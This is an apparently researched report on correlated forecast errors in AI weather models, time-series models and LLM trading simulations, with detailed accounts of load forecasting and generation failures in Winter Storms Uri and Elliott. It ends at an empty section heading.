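Weather services usually issue an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN, on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN. The AI ensembles' average forecasts missed records by 1.4–2.9°C, and the physics-based ensemble's by 2.8–4.1°C.

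With a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI ensembles on those measures, and 9–16% of records exceeded all its members. Much of the gap therefore came from using uncorrected physics-based output, which few weather services do. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, while the AI ensembles gave probabilities close to the actual frequency and scored better overall.

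The ranking depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but share only 317,268. When forecasts were checked against ERA5, the reconstruction that most AI models learn from, the physics-based ensemble sometimes predicted records better. When they were checked against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles were ahead again, but by a smaller margin. There, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in an AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

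In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN forecast the location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. A utility using FGN would therefore know better where to send repair crews but could underestimate the damage.

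Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, and winter storms may be harder for AI models. Garg and colleagues examined forecasts for places where the weather was far from normal during two heat waves, the 2021 Texas freeze and Winter Storm Elliott. Five days ahead, the AI models underestimated the cold by a further 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation that temperatures fell below normal. For heat, the corresponding shortfall was at most 0.28. ECMWF's AIFS had almost no shortfall in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, but one of about 0.44 in both winter storms.

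These figures make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers chose the places by how extreme the weather turned out to be. Even an ideal forecast of the mean would look too mild there. The researchers also didn't test any physics-based model. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite other studies in which AI models forecast the 2021 winter storm well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heat wave.

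### Do different weather models err together?

Having several AI models to choose from protects operators only if the models make different errors. Garg and colleagues ran ten of them from 30 dates spread over all four seasons and split the errors into a part common to all ten and a part specific to each. The common part made up

shared error / (shared error + average model-specific error),

where both errors are squared and averaged over the globe. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, which describes the large-scale flow of air, this ratio was about 0.50 after one day and 0.62 after eight. For temperature near the ground it was about 0.56 after one day. Ten equally accurate models with independent errors would score 0.1.

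The correlation between the errors of any two models reached about 0.6 after a week. By the variance formula given earlier, averaging ten such models reduces the typical error by 20%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent.

Part of the shared error comes from weather that nobody could have predicted, and a comparison without a physics-based model cannot show how large that part is. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models tended to forecast records at the same places and times, and took this as a sign of shared errors. But accurate models would also agree on records, so the agreement alone does not show that the models miss the same records.

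In the experiments, certain AI models underestimated the severity of extreme weather when used without correction, and their errors overlapped. None of the experiments included a grid operator, a retailer or a fleet. A joint failure would require many operators to rely on models with the same fault, their load models to pass the error on, and their staff to leave it uncorrected until it was too late to bring slow-starting power plants online. Each step is plausible, but the final error could go in either direction. In January 2026, for example, an error in the weather forecast for Winter Storm Fern contributed to demand forecasts that were too high.

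### Running both kinds of model

AI weather models also offer a defence against shared errors. Once trained, they can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, and Sun and colleagues estimate that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models. A weather service can therefore add a large AI ensemble to its physics-based one with little extra computing. Zhang and colleagues, despite their criticism, recommend funding and running both.

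During the heat wave of July 2022, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. GenCast, an AI ensemble, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. An operator with both ensembles would have had a reason to call in more reserves. In Brussels, however, the AI ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high, so an operator that always prepared for the more extreme forecast would sometimes pay for plants it did not need.

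A larger ensemble of the same model cannot replace a second kind of model. In the FourCastNet experiment, hundreds of forecasts for each storm all underestimated its strength. Most AI models also start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere, so an error in that estimate affects both kinds of forecast. Forecasters can check one kind against the other only as long as someone pays to run the physics-based model, which is more expensive.

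### Pre-trained time-series models

A shared model can also forecast demand. A pre-trained time-series model is a network that one developer fits to a very large collection of past series. Users enter their own recent data and get a forecast without fitting anything. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists 22 such models from the preceding few years. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), their use is growing in energy, transport, finance and cloud computing.

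If several operators use the same pre-trained model entirely unchanged, only their inputs differ. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues on people-related tasks, joint failures were more common when developers kept a shared model fixed. But a developer with time series from thousands of places may have data on freezes that no single operator has experienced, and the cyclone experiment suggests that such examples can help.

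Testing these models on past shocks is difficult. *TS-Fault* (2026) points out that their training data can only be partly inspected and often overlaps with public test data. A model that forecasts demand in April 2020 well may have learned from that series or from another city's lockdown, data that an operator in March 2020 did not have. *TS-Fault* avoids this problem by generating faults in the input data at the time of the test, so the model cannot have memorised them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* also generates new test data, but it filters out samples outside the original distribution, so a good score on that data doesn't show how a model would perform in extreme events.

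*Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026) proposes judging models by their time to recovery, the number of steps after a sudden change until the error returns to its earlier level. In the invented lockdown, where demand fell overnight by 8,000 MW, the Kalman filter with a reset recovers on the third day and the filter with drift on the fourteenth, if recovery means an error below 500 MW. The filter with neither would need about 41 years. All three have the same error on the first day, so time to recovery helps compare how models adapt to a lockdown but is of little use for a three-day storm, which may be over before any of them has adapted.

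Language models that predict the outcomes of events provide some evidence on whether different pre-trained models make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between such models' errors. It estimates that three of them are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the variance formula used here gives 1.2. Consulting a second and a third model therefore adds very little. Forecasts from a community of people were much more accurate than those of the best language model, with an error score of 0.084 against 0.161. The correlation of 0.77 cannot be assumed to apply to demand forecasts, because time-series models work from past numbers rather than from what people have written about an event.

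### Better traders in a riskier market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues simulated what happens when many language models act on shared information. They first gave seven models 64 trading situations, each with a price, an estimate of the asset's true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's decision that responded to the gap between price and value, and calculated how strongly the remaining parts were correlated.

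The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Having the same developer made no significant difference. The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same seven models.

As with the operators' forecast errors, averaging over more traders does not remove the shared part. In the experiment, a variance of 0.010 would remain however many traders were averaged, about half that of a single model (0.021).

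The second part of the study simulated a market with one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were language models, all running the same one of three models in any given market, and the others bought and sold at random. The price moved with the balance of orders. It stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.33 and 2.10, depending on the model.

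Ross and colleagues then gave every language model the same eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the gap between price and value grew to five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral. The share was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models.

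The title's claim combines findings from two experiments. In the first, more capable models behaved more alike, and in the second, models that all believed the same false information destabilised the market. The market experiment used only three models, so it does not establish that greater capability itself increases the damage. The shared error was also built into the design, because every trader received the same false comments.

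Smaller errors can outweigh a higher correlation, as in the earlier comparison of shared and separate models. Suppose the ten operators in the earlier example switch to better forecasts, which cut the standard deviation of each error from 300 to 200 MW but raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. The standard deviation of the total error still falls, from 2,225 to 1,811 MW. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the shared risk grows only if correlation rises faster than individual errors shrink.

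The simulation applies most directly to infrastructure whose operators share an input. A wrong weather forecast that every load model accepts resembles the false comments, and adding more operators does not average out the error. But a persuasive comment cannot override a load model's data, and a demand forecast does not change the temperature the way an order changes a price. A wrong market price can also persist for many rounds and later correct itself, whereas a grid must balance supply and demand at every moment and has reserves and dispatchers to absorb errors that the simulated market could not catch. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same effects occur outside their simulated market.

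## Winter Storm Uri: what the inquiries say about forecasts

In February 2021, Arctic air covered Texas and the south-central United States for more than a week. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, began cutting power to customers at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. By that evening it had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, and the cuts lasted more than 70 hours in total. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

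For more than two days, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of service, including plants that were already down before the storm. Its neighbours were short of power at the same time. SPP averaged 20,000 MW out of service for four days and cut off up to 2,718 MW of demand. MISO South, the part of MISO around Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, averaged 14,500 MW out of service for two days. MISO cut off up to 700 MW of demand there for lack of power, and ordered cuts totalling 2,000 MW to protect transmission lines.

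SPP and MISO could still import power from areas farther east that had escaped the worst cold, and these flows peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry only about 1,220 MW. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021), neither SPP nor Mexico had emergency power to send, but the links were far too small to cover the shortage anyway. Problems on neighbouring grids therefore explain little of the Texas blackout. They mattered more to SPP, whose largest power cuts came after MISO curtailed SPP's imports to protect an overloaded line.

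### What the seasonal plans assumed

Each autumn, grid operators forecast the coming winter's peak demand. They usually make a standard forecast, which the actual peak has an even chance of exceeding, and an extreme forecast, which it should exceed in only one winter in ten. In all three areas, even the extreme forecast was too low.

| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds forecast (MW) | 57,699 | 42,062 | 28,459 |
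| Extreme forecast (MW) | 67,208 | 44,452 | 29,562 |
| Highest demand served (MW) | 69,871 | 43,661 | 29,946 |
| Estimated peak without cuts or appeals to save power (MW) | 76,819 | 47,000 | 30,977 |
| Error of the extreme forecast | 12.5% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

FERC and NERC attribute these errors to the winters used to make the forecasts, most of which were mild. Mild winters have few days when backup electric heaters switch on across the South. In the inquiry's example of an older house with a heat pump, heating below 14°F takes two to nearly four times as much electricity as at 32°F.

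Two of the extreme forecasts barely used winter data. SPP added about 5% to its ordinary forecast. MISO added a margin based on how much the summer peak had varied over 30 years. Summers in MISO South are reliably hot and humid, so the margin was only 3.9%. Winter peaks there vary much more because of electric heating.

ERCOT's plan also assumed how much generating capacity would be out of service. For typical outages it used 8,616 MW, the average of the three winters from 2017–18 to 2019–20. Its extreme case allowed for 13,953 MW, although ERCOT had lost 14,702 MW in the freeze of February 2011. The consultancy ICF reports that the extreme demand forecast was based on that same winter's weather, so the plan combined the demand of a freeze like 2011's with fewer outages than that freeze had caused.

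Replacing the plan's assumptions one at a time gives a rough idea of which mattered more. The plan counted on 82,513 MW of capacity.

| Demand | Outages | Spare capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| As planned (67,208 MW) | As planned (13,953 MW) | 1,352 |
| As estimated afterwards (76,819 MW) | As planned | −8,259 |
| As planned | Average during the cuts (34,000 MW) | −18,695 |
| As estimated afterwards | Average during the cuts | −28,306 |

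The last shortfall is larger than the 20,000 MW that ERCOT cut, so the plan's figures and the inquiry's are not fully consistent. Still, the error in the outage assumption was about twice the error in the demand forecast. The demand error alone would have left ERCOT short, even if outages had not exceeded the plan.

ERCOT considered extreme outages and very low wind in separate scenarios, although one storm can easily bring both along with extreme demand. Combining all three would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW. MISO did combine extreme demand with high outages, and projected a shortage of 5,591 MW for its whole area. It still expected to have enough power for the winter because its surveys indicated reliable fuel deliveries and plant owners had taken measures against severe cold.

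### Forecasts in the week before

The cold was forecast, and Texas had seen similar cold before. ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January that temperatures might resemble those of 2011. On 8 February he called the outlook the "most challenging, worrisome forecast since I joined ERCOT" and compared the coming weather with the freezes of 1989 and 2011. Dallas and Houston both had colder days in 1983.

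Local temperatures were harder to predict. One plant owner in ERCOT reported that the low on 15 February was 13°F below the previous day's forecast, and another found that Austin was 8°F colder than forecast that night. But errors in the load forecasts for 15 February, the first day of the cuts, shrank quickly as the day approached. Positive figures mean the operator underestimated peak demand.

| Forecast made | ERCOT | MISO South | SPP |
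|---|---|---|---|
| Five days ahead | 8.95% | 17.87% | about 4% |
| Four days ahead | 4.60% | 15.16% | 2.8% |
| Three days ahead | 4.12% | 12.54% | 2.6% |
| One day ahead | 0.05% | 1.17% | −2.99% |

ERCOT normally uses one forecasting model for a whole day, but it adjusted for the storm by using different models for different hours that week. An SPP team that studies forecast risks warned control-room staff that the week's load forecasts might be too low. By the day before, the three operators' errors were small and no longer all in the same direction. In December 2022, by contrast, most grid operators underestimated demand.

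### Demand that no meter recorded

ERCOT's forecast was probably less accurate than its 0.05% error suggests, because nobody knows what demand would have been on 15 February. Adding the power cut to the power delivered gives only a rough estimate, since ERCOT's data show the cuts it requested, not those utilities made. Fallen power lines disconnected other customers, and some people used less because operators asked them to. When a utility reconnects a neighbourhood after a long outage, heaters all come on together, so demand is briefly higher than it would have been without the cut.

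ERCOT estimated the hourly figures by rerunning its load model with the actual weather. If it estimated the peak the same way, the comparison mostly shows that the day-ahead weather forecast was good, because an error in how the model treats extreme cold would appear in both the forecast and the "actual" figure and cancel out.

The independent estimates described earlier allow for a much larger error. A forecast of about 76.8 GW was 12% below the estimate from the building simulation by Skiles and colleagues, and about 5% above the estimate from the regression by Gruber and colleagues. The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that ERCOT's model had learned how Texans use electricity in a deep freeze.

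According to ICF, the day-ahead demand forecast for 8 a.m. on 15 February was 74.5 GW, more than 7 GW above the extreme case in the seasonal plan. ERCOT therefore knew before the cuts began that demand would exceed anything it had planned for.

### Wind and ice

If ice stops the turbines, a forecast that predicts the wind correctly can still get the power output wrong. Icing began to affect wind farms in SPP on 8 February. On 10 February, wind farms in ERCOT with a combined rating of 8,900 MW shut down or reduced their output, almost all because of ice on the blades. They did not recover until temperatures rose above freezing late the following week.

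NREL, the US national laboratory for renewable energy, estimated that northern Texas lost 15 GW of wind capacity to ice or low temperatures. Another 15 GW kept generating as forecast. The largest wind forecast error was therefore in how many turbines could run, and most of that information was available before 15 February if owners reported it promptly. According to Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, ERCOT's control-room staff had also been able to switch to extreme-weather wind forecasts from two vendors since 2018. ERCOT uses the selected forecast in the studies it uses to decide which other plants to start.

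The seasonal plan assumed 7,070 MW of wind power at the winter peak, and 1,791 MW in its low-wind scenario. Wind farms produced an average of 3,100 MW from 15 to 17 February, though output fell to about 500 MW at one point. The average was above the low-wind scenario but about 4,000 MW below the ordinary assumption, a shortfall equal to a fifth of the largest power cuts. NREL found that 15,000 MW of gas, coal and nuclear plants went offline on the morning of 15 February alone.

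### Which of these models were learned

The forecasts and assumptions behind the preparations came from very different methods, and some hardly count as models.

| Forecast or assumption | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Mainly equations of the atmosphere | Physics-based |
| Load up to a week ahead | Past demand and weather | Learned |
| ERCOT's seasonal peak | Statistical analysis of past winters | Learned |
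| ERCOT's typical plant outages | Average of three winters | Learned, in the simplest sense |
| MISO's extreme winter peak | Winter forecast plus a margin from past summers | Learned margin, applied by a fixed rule |
| SPP's extreme winter peak | Ordinary forecast plus about 5% | Fixed rule |
| Gas plants without guaranteed fuel | Counted at full capacity | Fixed rule |

The learned models that staff updated every day had the smallest errors, and the seasonal plans had the largest. A more sophisticated seasonal model fitted to the same mild winters would have had the same gap in its data. FERC and NERC suggest two changes to the data, which leave the choice of algorithm open. They would add a scenario built only from severe winters, and use winter peaks instead of summer peaks for MISO's margin.

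### Did the forecasts cause the blackout?

The timing is strong evidence against that explanation. At 8 p.m. on 14 February, ERCOT was supplying 69,871 MW, a winter record and more than its extreme seasonal forecast. It started cutting off customers about five hours later because power plants were failing rapidly. The grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, plants supplying about another 17,000 MW could have disconnected automatically, possibly blacking out the whole grid.

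FERC and NERC counted 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failures to start at 1,045 generating units in the three areas. Freezing caused 44.2% of them, and fuel problems, mostly a lack of natural gas, caused 31.4%. Another 21% were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell. A higher load forecast would not have fixed frozen pressure sensors or iced turbines.

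In 81% of the outages caused by freezing, the air was still warmer than the lowest temperature the unit was said to be designed for. Even with a perfect temperature forecast, an operator relying on the owners' stated limits would have expected most of those units to keep running.

A forecast of outages would have been more useful. In the cold spell of January 2018, outages rose as temperatures fell, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.7 for most of the cities studied. An operator could have fitted a model to that relationship, but in 2021 the model would have had to extrapolate to colder weather, with the difficulties described earlier.

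### What better forecasts could have changed

Better load forecasts three to five days ahead might have led operators to start more plants early. The standard market for next-day gas trades only on business days, and the weekend before the cuts included a public holiday, so gas plants told by early on Friday 12 February to run through Tuesday had a better chance of buying fuel. That decision depended on the forecast made three days ahead, which was still about 3,200 MW too low for ERCOT and about 3,900 MW too low for MISO South.

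Operators acted before they had exact forecasts. On 11 February, MISO called on about 8,500 MW of plants that need more than 24 hours to start, including 5,500 MW in the South. SPP began committing plants several days ahead, including quick-starting ones, so that the plants could buy gas before the weekend. More orders of this kind would have helped only while gas was available. At 9 a.m. on 13 February, two days before the cuts, 25 gas units in ERCOT and SPP lost output because of fuel shortages, and 17 of them had firm contracts for at least part of their supply.

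Recalling plants from maintenance had less potential to reduce the shortage. ERCOT had 3,079 MW of planned outages at the start of 8 February, about 15% of its largest power cut, so returning all those plants to service would still have left most of the shortage. It cancelled 75 planned outages that month. MISO cancelled 168 and paid more than $5.1 million to delay maintenance at a nuclear plant of over 1,000 MW.

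The greatest missed opportunity may have been preparing the public and the utilities for long power cuts. ERCOT told the state regulator on 12 February that it might have to declare an emergency, and posted a public notice the next day. But utilities had planned for much smaller and shorter cuts. They had set aside so many circuits for hospitals and for automatic emergency disconnection that some utilities could not rotate the outages, and the same homes stayed dark for days. If someone had forecast the loss of 34,000 MW of generation and the forecast had been believed, utilities would have had reason to revise those plans, and households would have had reason to find somewhere warm to stay.

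### One assumption about the cold

The seasonal plans, the power plants and the gas system all depended on the region rarely getting this cold. Many southern plants are built without the enclosures usual in the north. Gas wells and processing equipment also froze. Texas gas production fell as much as 70% below its January average, compared with a fall of 22% in 2011. SPP had planned on 29,965 MW of gas-fired capacity, but at the worst point fuel problems alone made more than half of it unavailable.

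This is a common-mode failure on the supply side. In NERC's assessment for that winter, ERCOT expected to have about 50% more capacity than it needed for an ordinary peak, SPP about 59% and MISO about 49%, yet all three shed load. Extra plants provide little protection if they freeze in the same weather or depend on the same frozen wells.

A cascade then made the shortage worse. None of the gas producers surveyed had registered their facilities as critical before the storm, so utilities did not know to spare them when cutting off customers. Loss of power caused about a fifth of the fall in gas production, which left power plants with less fuel. FERC and NERC could not separate the effect of the deliberate cuts from that of storm damage to power lines. But 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had them before ERCOT cut off any customers, so the cold had already created a shortage by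 then.

After the 2011 storm, investigators recommended protecting plants against freezing, but owners objected that they might not recover the cost. How much was worth spending depended on how often they expected such cold. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later valued the electricity lost in 2021 at $4.3 billion. If such a storm comes once in ten years, preventing that loss is worth up to $430 million a year. One industry comment submitted after the 2011 storm suggested that the next might be 30 years away, which by the same calculation would justify only about $143 million a year.

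## Winter Storm Elliott: demand underestimated by most grid operators at once

During Winter Storm Elliott, demand in PJM peaked at about 136,000 MW on 23 December 2022. PJM had forecast 127,000 MW for that day, although its seasonal plan had assumed an ordinary winter peak of 136,867 MW. The demand was unprecedented for December, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of PJM's review. PJM had served more in other winter months, with a record of 143,225 MW in February 2015. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, by contrast, the seasonal plans were far too low, but the last forecasts before the blackout were close.

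The storm was about 2,000 miles wide and lasted from 21 to 26 December. Most grid operators in its path underestimated demand, making the storm the closest documented case of separate operators' load models being wrong at the same time.

### Forecast and actual peaks

The table compares forecasts with the highest demand each operator served. The two approximate forecasts are calculated from percentage errors that S&P Global reported. ERCOT's last two rows come from its public report on the storm (ERCOT, 2023). The figures for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies power to about ten million people in seven states, come from its *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report*.

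| Operator | Day in December | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | 22 | about 42,900 | 47,157 | 9% |
| ERCOT | 22 | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |
| ERCOT | 23 | about 71,000 | 73,910 | 4% |
| MISO | 23 | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% |
| PJM | 23 | 127,000 | about 136,000 | 6.6% |
| TVA | 23 | 31,163 | 33,425 | 6.8% |
| ERCOT | 24 | 64,614 | 65,570 | 1.5% |
| ERCOT | 25 | 58,262 | 60,870 | 4.3% |

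S&P Global's article gives the same gap between forecast and actual demand, 5,883 MW, for ERCOT on 22 December and MISO on 23 December. This looks like a copying mistake but may be a coincidence, so the figures need checking. ERCOT's report confirms its actual peak, and hourly figures from FERC and NERC imply a peak of about 105,900 MW for MISO. MISO's gap also roughly matches the 5.5% forecast error reported by one of its own committees. If there was a copying mistake, it was more likely in ERCOT's forecast.

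For PJM, the article gives a peak of roughly 140,500 MW and an error of 8%, but that peak would mean an error of 9.6%. The 136,000 MW in PJM's own report fits better. PJM had also paid customers to reduce demand by about 1,100 MW that day, and adding this back gives 137,100 MW, which is 8% above the forecast. The article's peak may be an early estimate, since PJM at first estimated such reductions at 7,400 MW over two days and later lowered this to 3,500 MW.

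TVA's true error was larger than the table shows, because its industrial customers were still using about 1,600 MW less than normal at TVA's request when demand peaked on the evening of 23 December. Without that reduction, the peak would have been about 35,000 MW and the error about 11%. FERC and NERC correct for such reductions. Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Reveal Disturbing Details from Winter Storm Elliott Inquiry* (2023) reports that, by their figures, an unnamed balancing authority's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was 11.6% too low.

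The inquiry groups together eight balancing authorities in the worst-hit area: the two Duke companies, Southern, PJM, TVA, Dominion Energy South Carolina, Santee Cooper, and the jointly run Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E/KU). FERC and NERC examined the forecasts each one made one, two, three and four days before the peaks of 23 and 24 December. Only eight of these 64 forecasts were too high. The average size of the error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. On every day in December before the storm, PJM had kept its error for the daily peak within its 3% target.

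The 64 forecasts cover eight operators, two days and one storm, so they are not 64 separate pieces of evidence. But the underestimates are more striking than the count alone suggests, because grid operators normally overestimate demand. Kavulla, of the power producer NRG, told S&P Global that they typically do this so that more plants are ready. ERCOT said its own day-ahead forecast is usually too high for the same reason.

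### The operators' explanations

Temperatures in parts of PJM fell by 29°F in 12 hours on 23 December, compared with a previous record of 22°F in 2014, and TVA reported a drop of 46°F in five hours. In such cold, heaters that normally switch on and off run continuously, so demand stays high overnight instead of dipping. Gusts of up to 60 miles an hour raised demand further by driving cold air into buildings. FERC and NERC cite older research in which such leaks account for 30–75% of the heat that homes need in winter. A model that includes temperature but not wind would miss this effect.

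The storm also arrived on a holiday weekend. Most operators expected the holiday to lower demand, as it usually does, but the inquiry found that the usual drop did not occur in the extreme cold.

Few of the operators had data on comparable days. A MISO spokesperson told S&P Global that no December day in its records was nearly as cold as 23 December was expected to be. SPP had too little data on extreme wind chill, and its models may also have lowered the forecast because of snow and ice that never came. At 8 a.m. on 23 December, the average temperature across TVA's area was 3°F, the lowest since February 1996.

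Most of the eight balancing authorities fitted their models to only three years of data. TVA would have needed almost 27 years of data to include a morning that cold, but using data that old would have caused other problems, because the number of homes and the way people heat them change over that time. Even between 2019 and 2022, demand in TVA's area rose by nearly 3%, so forecasts from a model that ignored this growth might be one or two percentage points too low even without a storm.

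These explanations are plausible, but they also suit the operators, since a poor forecast is easier to excuse when the event is unprecedented. The inquiry found differences between operators' forecasts that the weather alone does not explain. Operators that understood what drives their demand in extreme cold made better forecasts. Those that worked with their forecasting suppliers did somewhat better than those that treated the supplier's model as a black box.

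### How a regression misses such a day

A simple load model can consist of 24 linear regressions, one for each hour of the day, so that a degree of cold can add more demand at 8 a.m. than at 3 a.m. Fitted to three years of data, each equation has about 1,100 days to draw on but only three Christmases. In this invented example, the equation for 8 a.m. is

demand = 18,000 + 200 × (65 − T) − 1,500 × H,

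where T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and H is 1 on a holiday and 0 otherwise. The weather forecast for the morning is 10°F, and the operator treats the day as a holiday. The temperature then falls to 3°F, the holiday does not lower demand, and backup heaters add 1,100 MW that the equation leaves out.

| Calculation | Demand at 8 a.m. (MW) | Too low by (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 27,500 | 4,000 |
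| With the actual temperature | 28,900 | 2,600 |
| With the actual temperature and no holiday reduction | 30,400 | 1,100 |
| Actual demand | 31,500 | 0 |

The second row is a backcast, which removes about a third of the error. The real backcasts that operators ran after Elliott also left some error.

The example also suggests why the operators' errors had the same sign. The weather forecast was too warm, and the equation included a holiday reduction that did not apply and left out backup heaters. Each of these lowered the demand forecast, so the errors added up instead of cancelling. The same equation might be accurate on a mild Christmas.

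If the software subtracted the holiday effect twice, the forecast would be 26,000 MW, which is 5,500 MW too low. ERCOT's main forecasting system had this fault in December 2022.

### Suppliers and backup systems

ERCOT builds its main forecast with Itron's software and blames the double counting on an upgrade that went live on 6 December. According to ERCOT, the resulting forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low, so it switched to backup models developed by vendors. Their forecasts were also too low, but by less.

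Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said in a presentation that the backup system, from General Electric (GE), could use only one weather provider. He expected that the Itron models would have had smaller errors if they had been working. GE defended its software and told S&P Global it was helping ERCOT configure the software properly. Itron denied that its own software was at fault. It believed ERCOT had set the upgraded forecasts aside because ERCOT hadn't had time to test the new features thoroughly.

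These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both companies' versions imply that ERCOT did not rely on the faulty holiday forecasts at the height of the storm. The fault worsened ERCOT's forecasts mainly by forcing it to use a weaker backup. ERCOT blames its errors primarily on the upgrade, but its largest day-ahead error was for 22 December, before the days on which it describes the holiday problem. On the 22nd, the cold front reached the major cities several hours earlier than forecast, and temperatures fell further than forecast. Dan Woodfin, who runs ERCOT's system operations, said that the cold came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had predicted.

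The evidence suggests that shared software does not explain the wider pattern, although Itron's software covers about 65% of the peak load in nine grid operators. SPP used systems from GE and Enverus along with its own, and had the largest error in the table. ERCOT's GE backup also gave forecasts that were too low. TVA used Itron's software and a second forecasting product called Tesla. The 65% figure also excludes TVA, Duke and Southern, which are utilities outside the nine.

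Operators with different suppliers therefore erred in the same direction. The storm and short records of mild winters are enough to explain this without a common software fault. A shared method may still have made some of the errors larger. To find out, researchers would have to compare Itron's customers with other operators that the cold hit equally hard.

In March 2023, ERCOT announced that it would buy a load forecast from an additional supplier, develop models specifically for extreme cold, buy more raw weather forecasts, and test software upgrades on holidays and other unusual days. It had not yet chosen the supplier, so the announcement is not evidence that adding one reduces errors. A new supplier should help if the old backup was poor, but it would help less in another storm like Elliott if it fitted its model to the same mild winters. The models for extreme cold address that problem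 more directly.

ERCOT already took a simpler precaution with its wind and solar forecasts. Its meteorologists suspected the usual forecasts would be too high, so staff switched to more cautious ones on 22 December. The wind forecast they chose turned out to be too low, which is the safer mistake. The usual one would have been slightly too high during that evening's peak.

### When the neighbours are short too

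In the US part of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the country east of the Rockies, demand rose by 132,000 MW in 14 hours. Operators from the central plains to the Atlantic all reached peak demand within 36 hours of one another. As in the earlier reserve calculation, sharing spare capacity helps much less when everyone needs it at once.

LG&E/KU lost its imports one after another on 23 December. Its own plants were producing less than planned, partly because of low gas pressure, and it was importing 400 MW from PJM. At 4:29 p.m. PJM stopped these imports because its own plants were failing and its demand was rising. TVA then supplied 400 MW, although it had cut off customers that morning. By 6 p.m. TVA needed the power back, and LG&E/KU began the first emergency load shedding in its history, which affected 54,637 customers.

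For each operator, the table shows the largest cuts that FERC, NERC and Power Magazine report, and the help the operator had lost or could not get.

| Operator | Time | Largest cut (MW) | Missing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | 23 December, morning | over 1,500 | Half of PJM's 500 MW |
| LG&E/KU | 23 December, evening | over 300 | 400 MW from PJM, then 400 MW from TVA |
| TVA | 24 December, morning | about 3,200 | Imports, reduced twice |
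| Duke Energy Carolinas | 24 December, morning | 1,000 | Power from PJM |
| Duke Energy Progress | 24 December, morning | 961 | Purchased power |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | 24 December, morning | 95 | Neighbours also short |
| Santee Cooper | 24 December, morning | 86 | Neighbours also short |

Together, the cuts exceeded 5,400 MW, the largest controlled load shedding on record in the Eastern Interconnection. Shortages were not the only reason grid operators sent less power to their neighbors. PJM halved its supply to TVA on the first morning because the flow had overloaded equipment on PJM's network.

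One operator's precautions can achieve little when its neighbours have emergencies of their own, as TVA's second day of cuts shows. After the first cuts, TVA forecast that on 24 December it would need 6% more power than it had available from its own plants and contracts. It bought 20% on the market to cover the shortfall, but early that morning other operators cut off these supplies because of their own emergencies. TVA then ordered cuts about twice as large as on the day before.

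Help from outside the worst-hit area was more dependable. Florida Power and Light supplied Southern, which in turn sold 100 MW to Dominion Energy South Carolina. Dominion reconnected its customers nine minutes after ordering their power cut. PJM drew five times on an agreement with operators in the Northeast that let it use up to 1,500 MW of their reserves. MISO underestimated its own demand by 5.6% but still increased its exports to TVA throughout 23 December.

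Imports disappeared mainly because power plants failed. PJM underestimated demand on 23 December by about 9,000 MW, but it lost about 20,000 MW of generation between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. FERC and NERC estimate that, at the worst moments, the US part of the Eastern Interconnection had only 15,000 to 20,000 MW to spare, including plants that were not running. Demand there peaked at about 482,000 MW during the storm.

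### Plant failures and forecast errors

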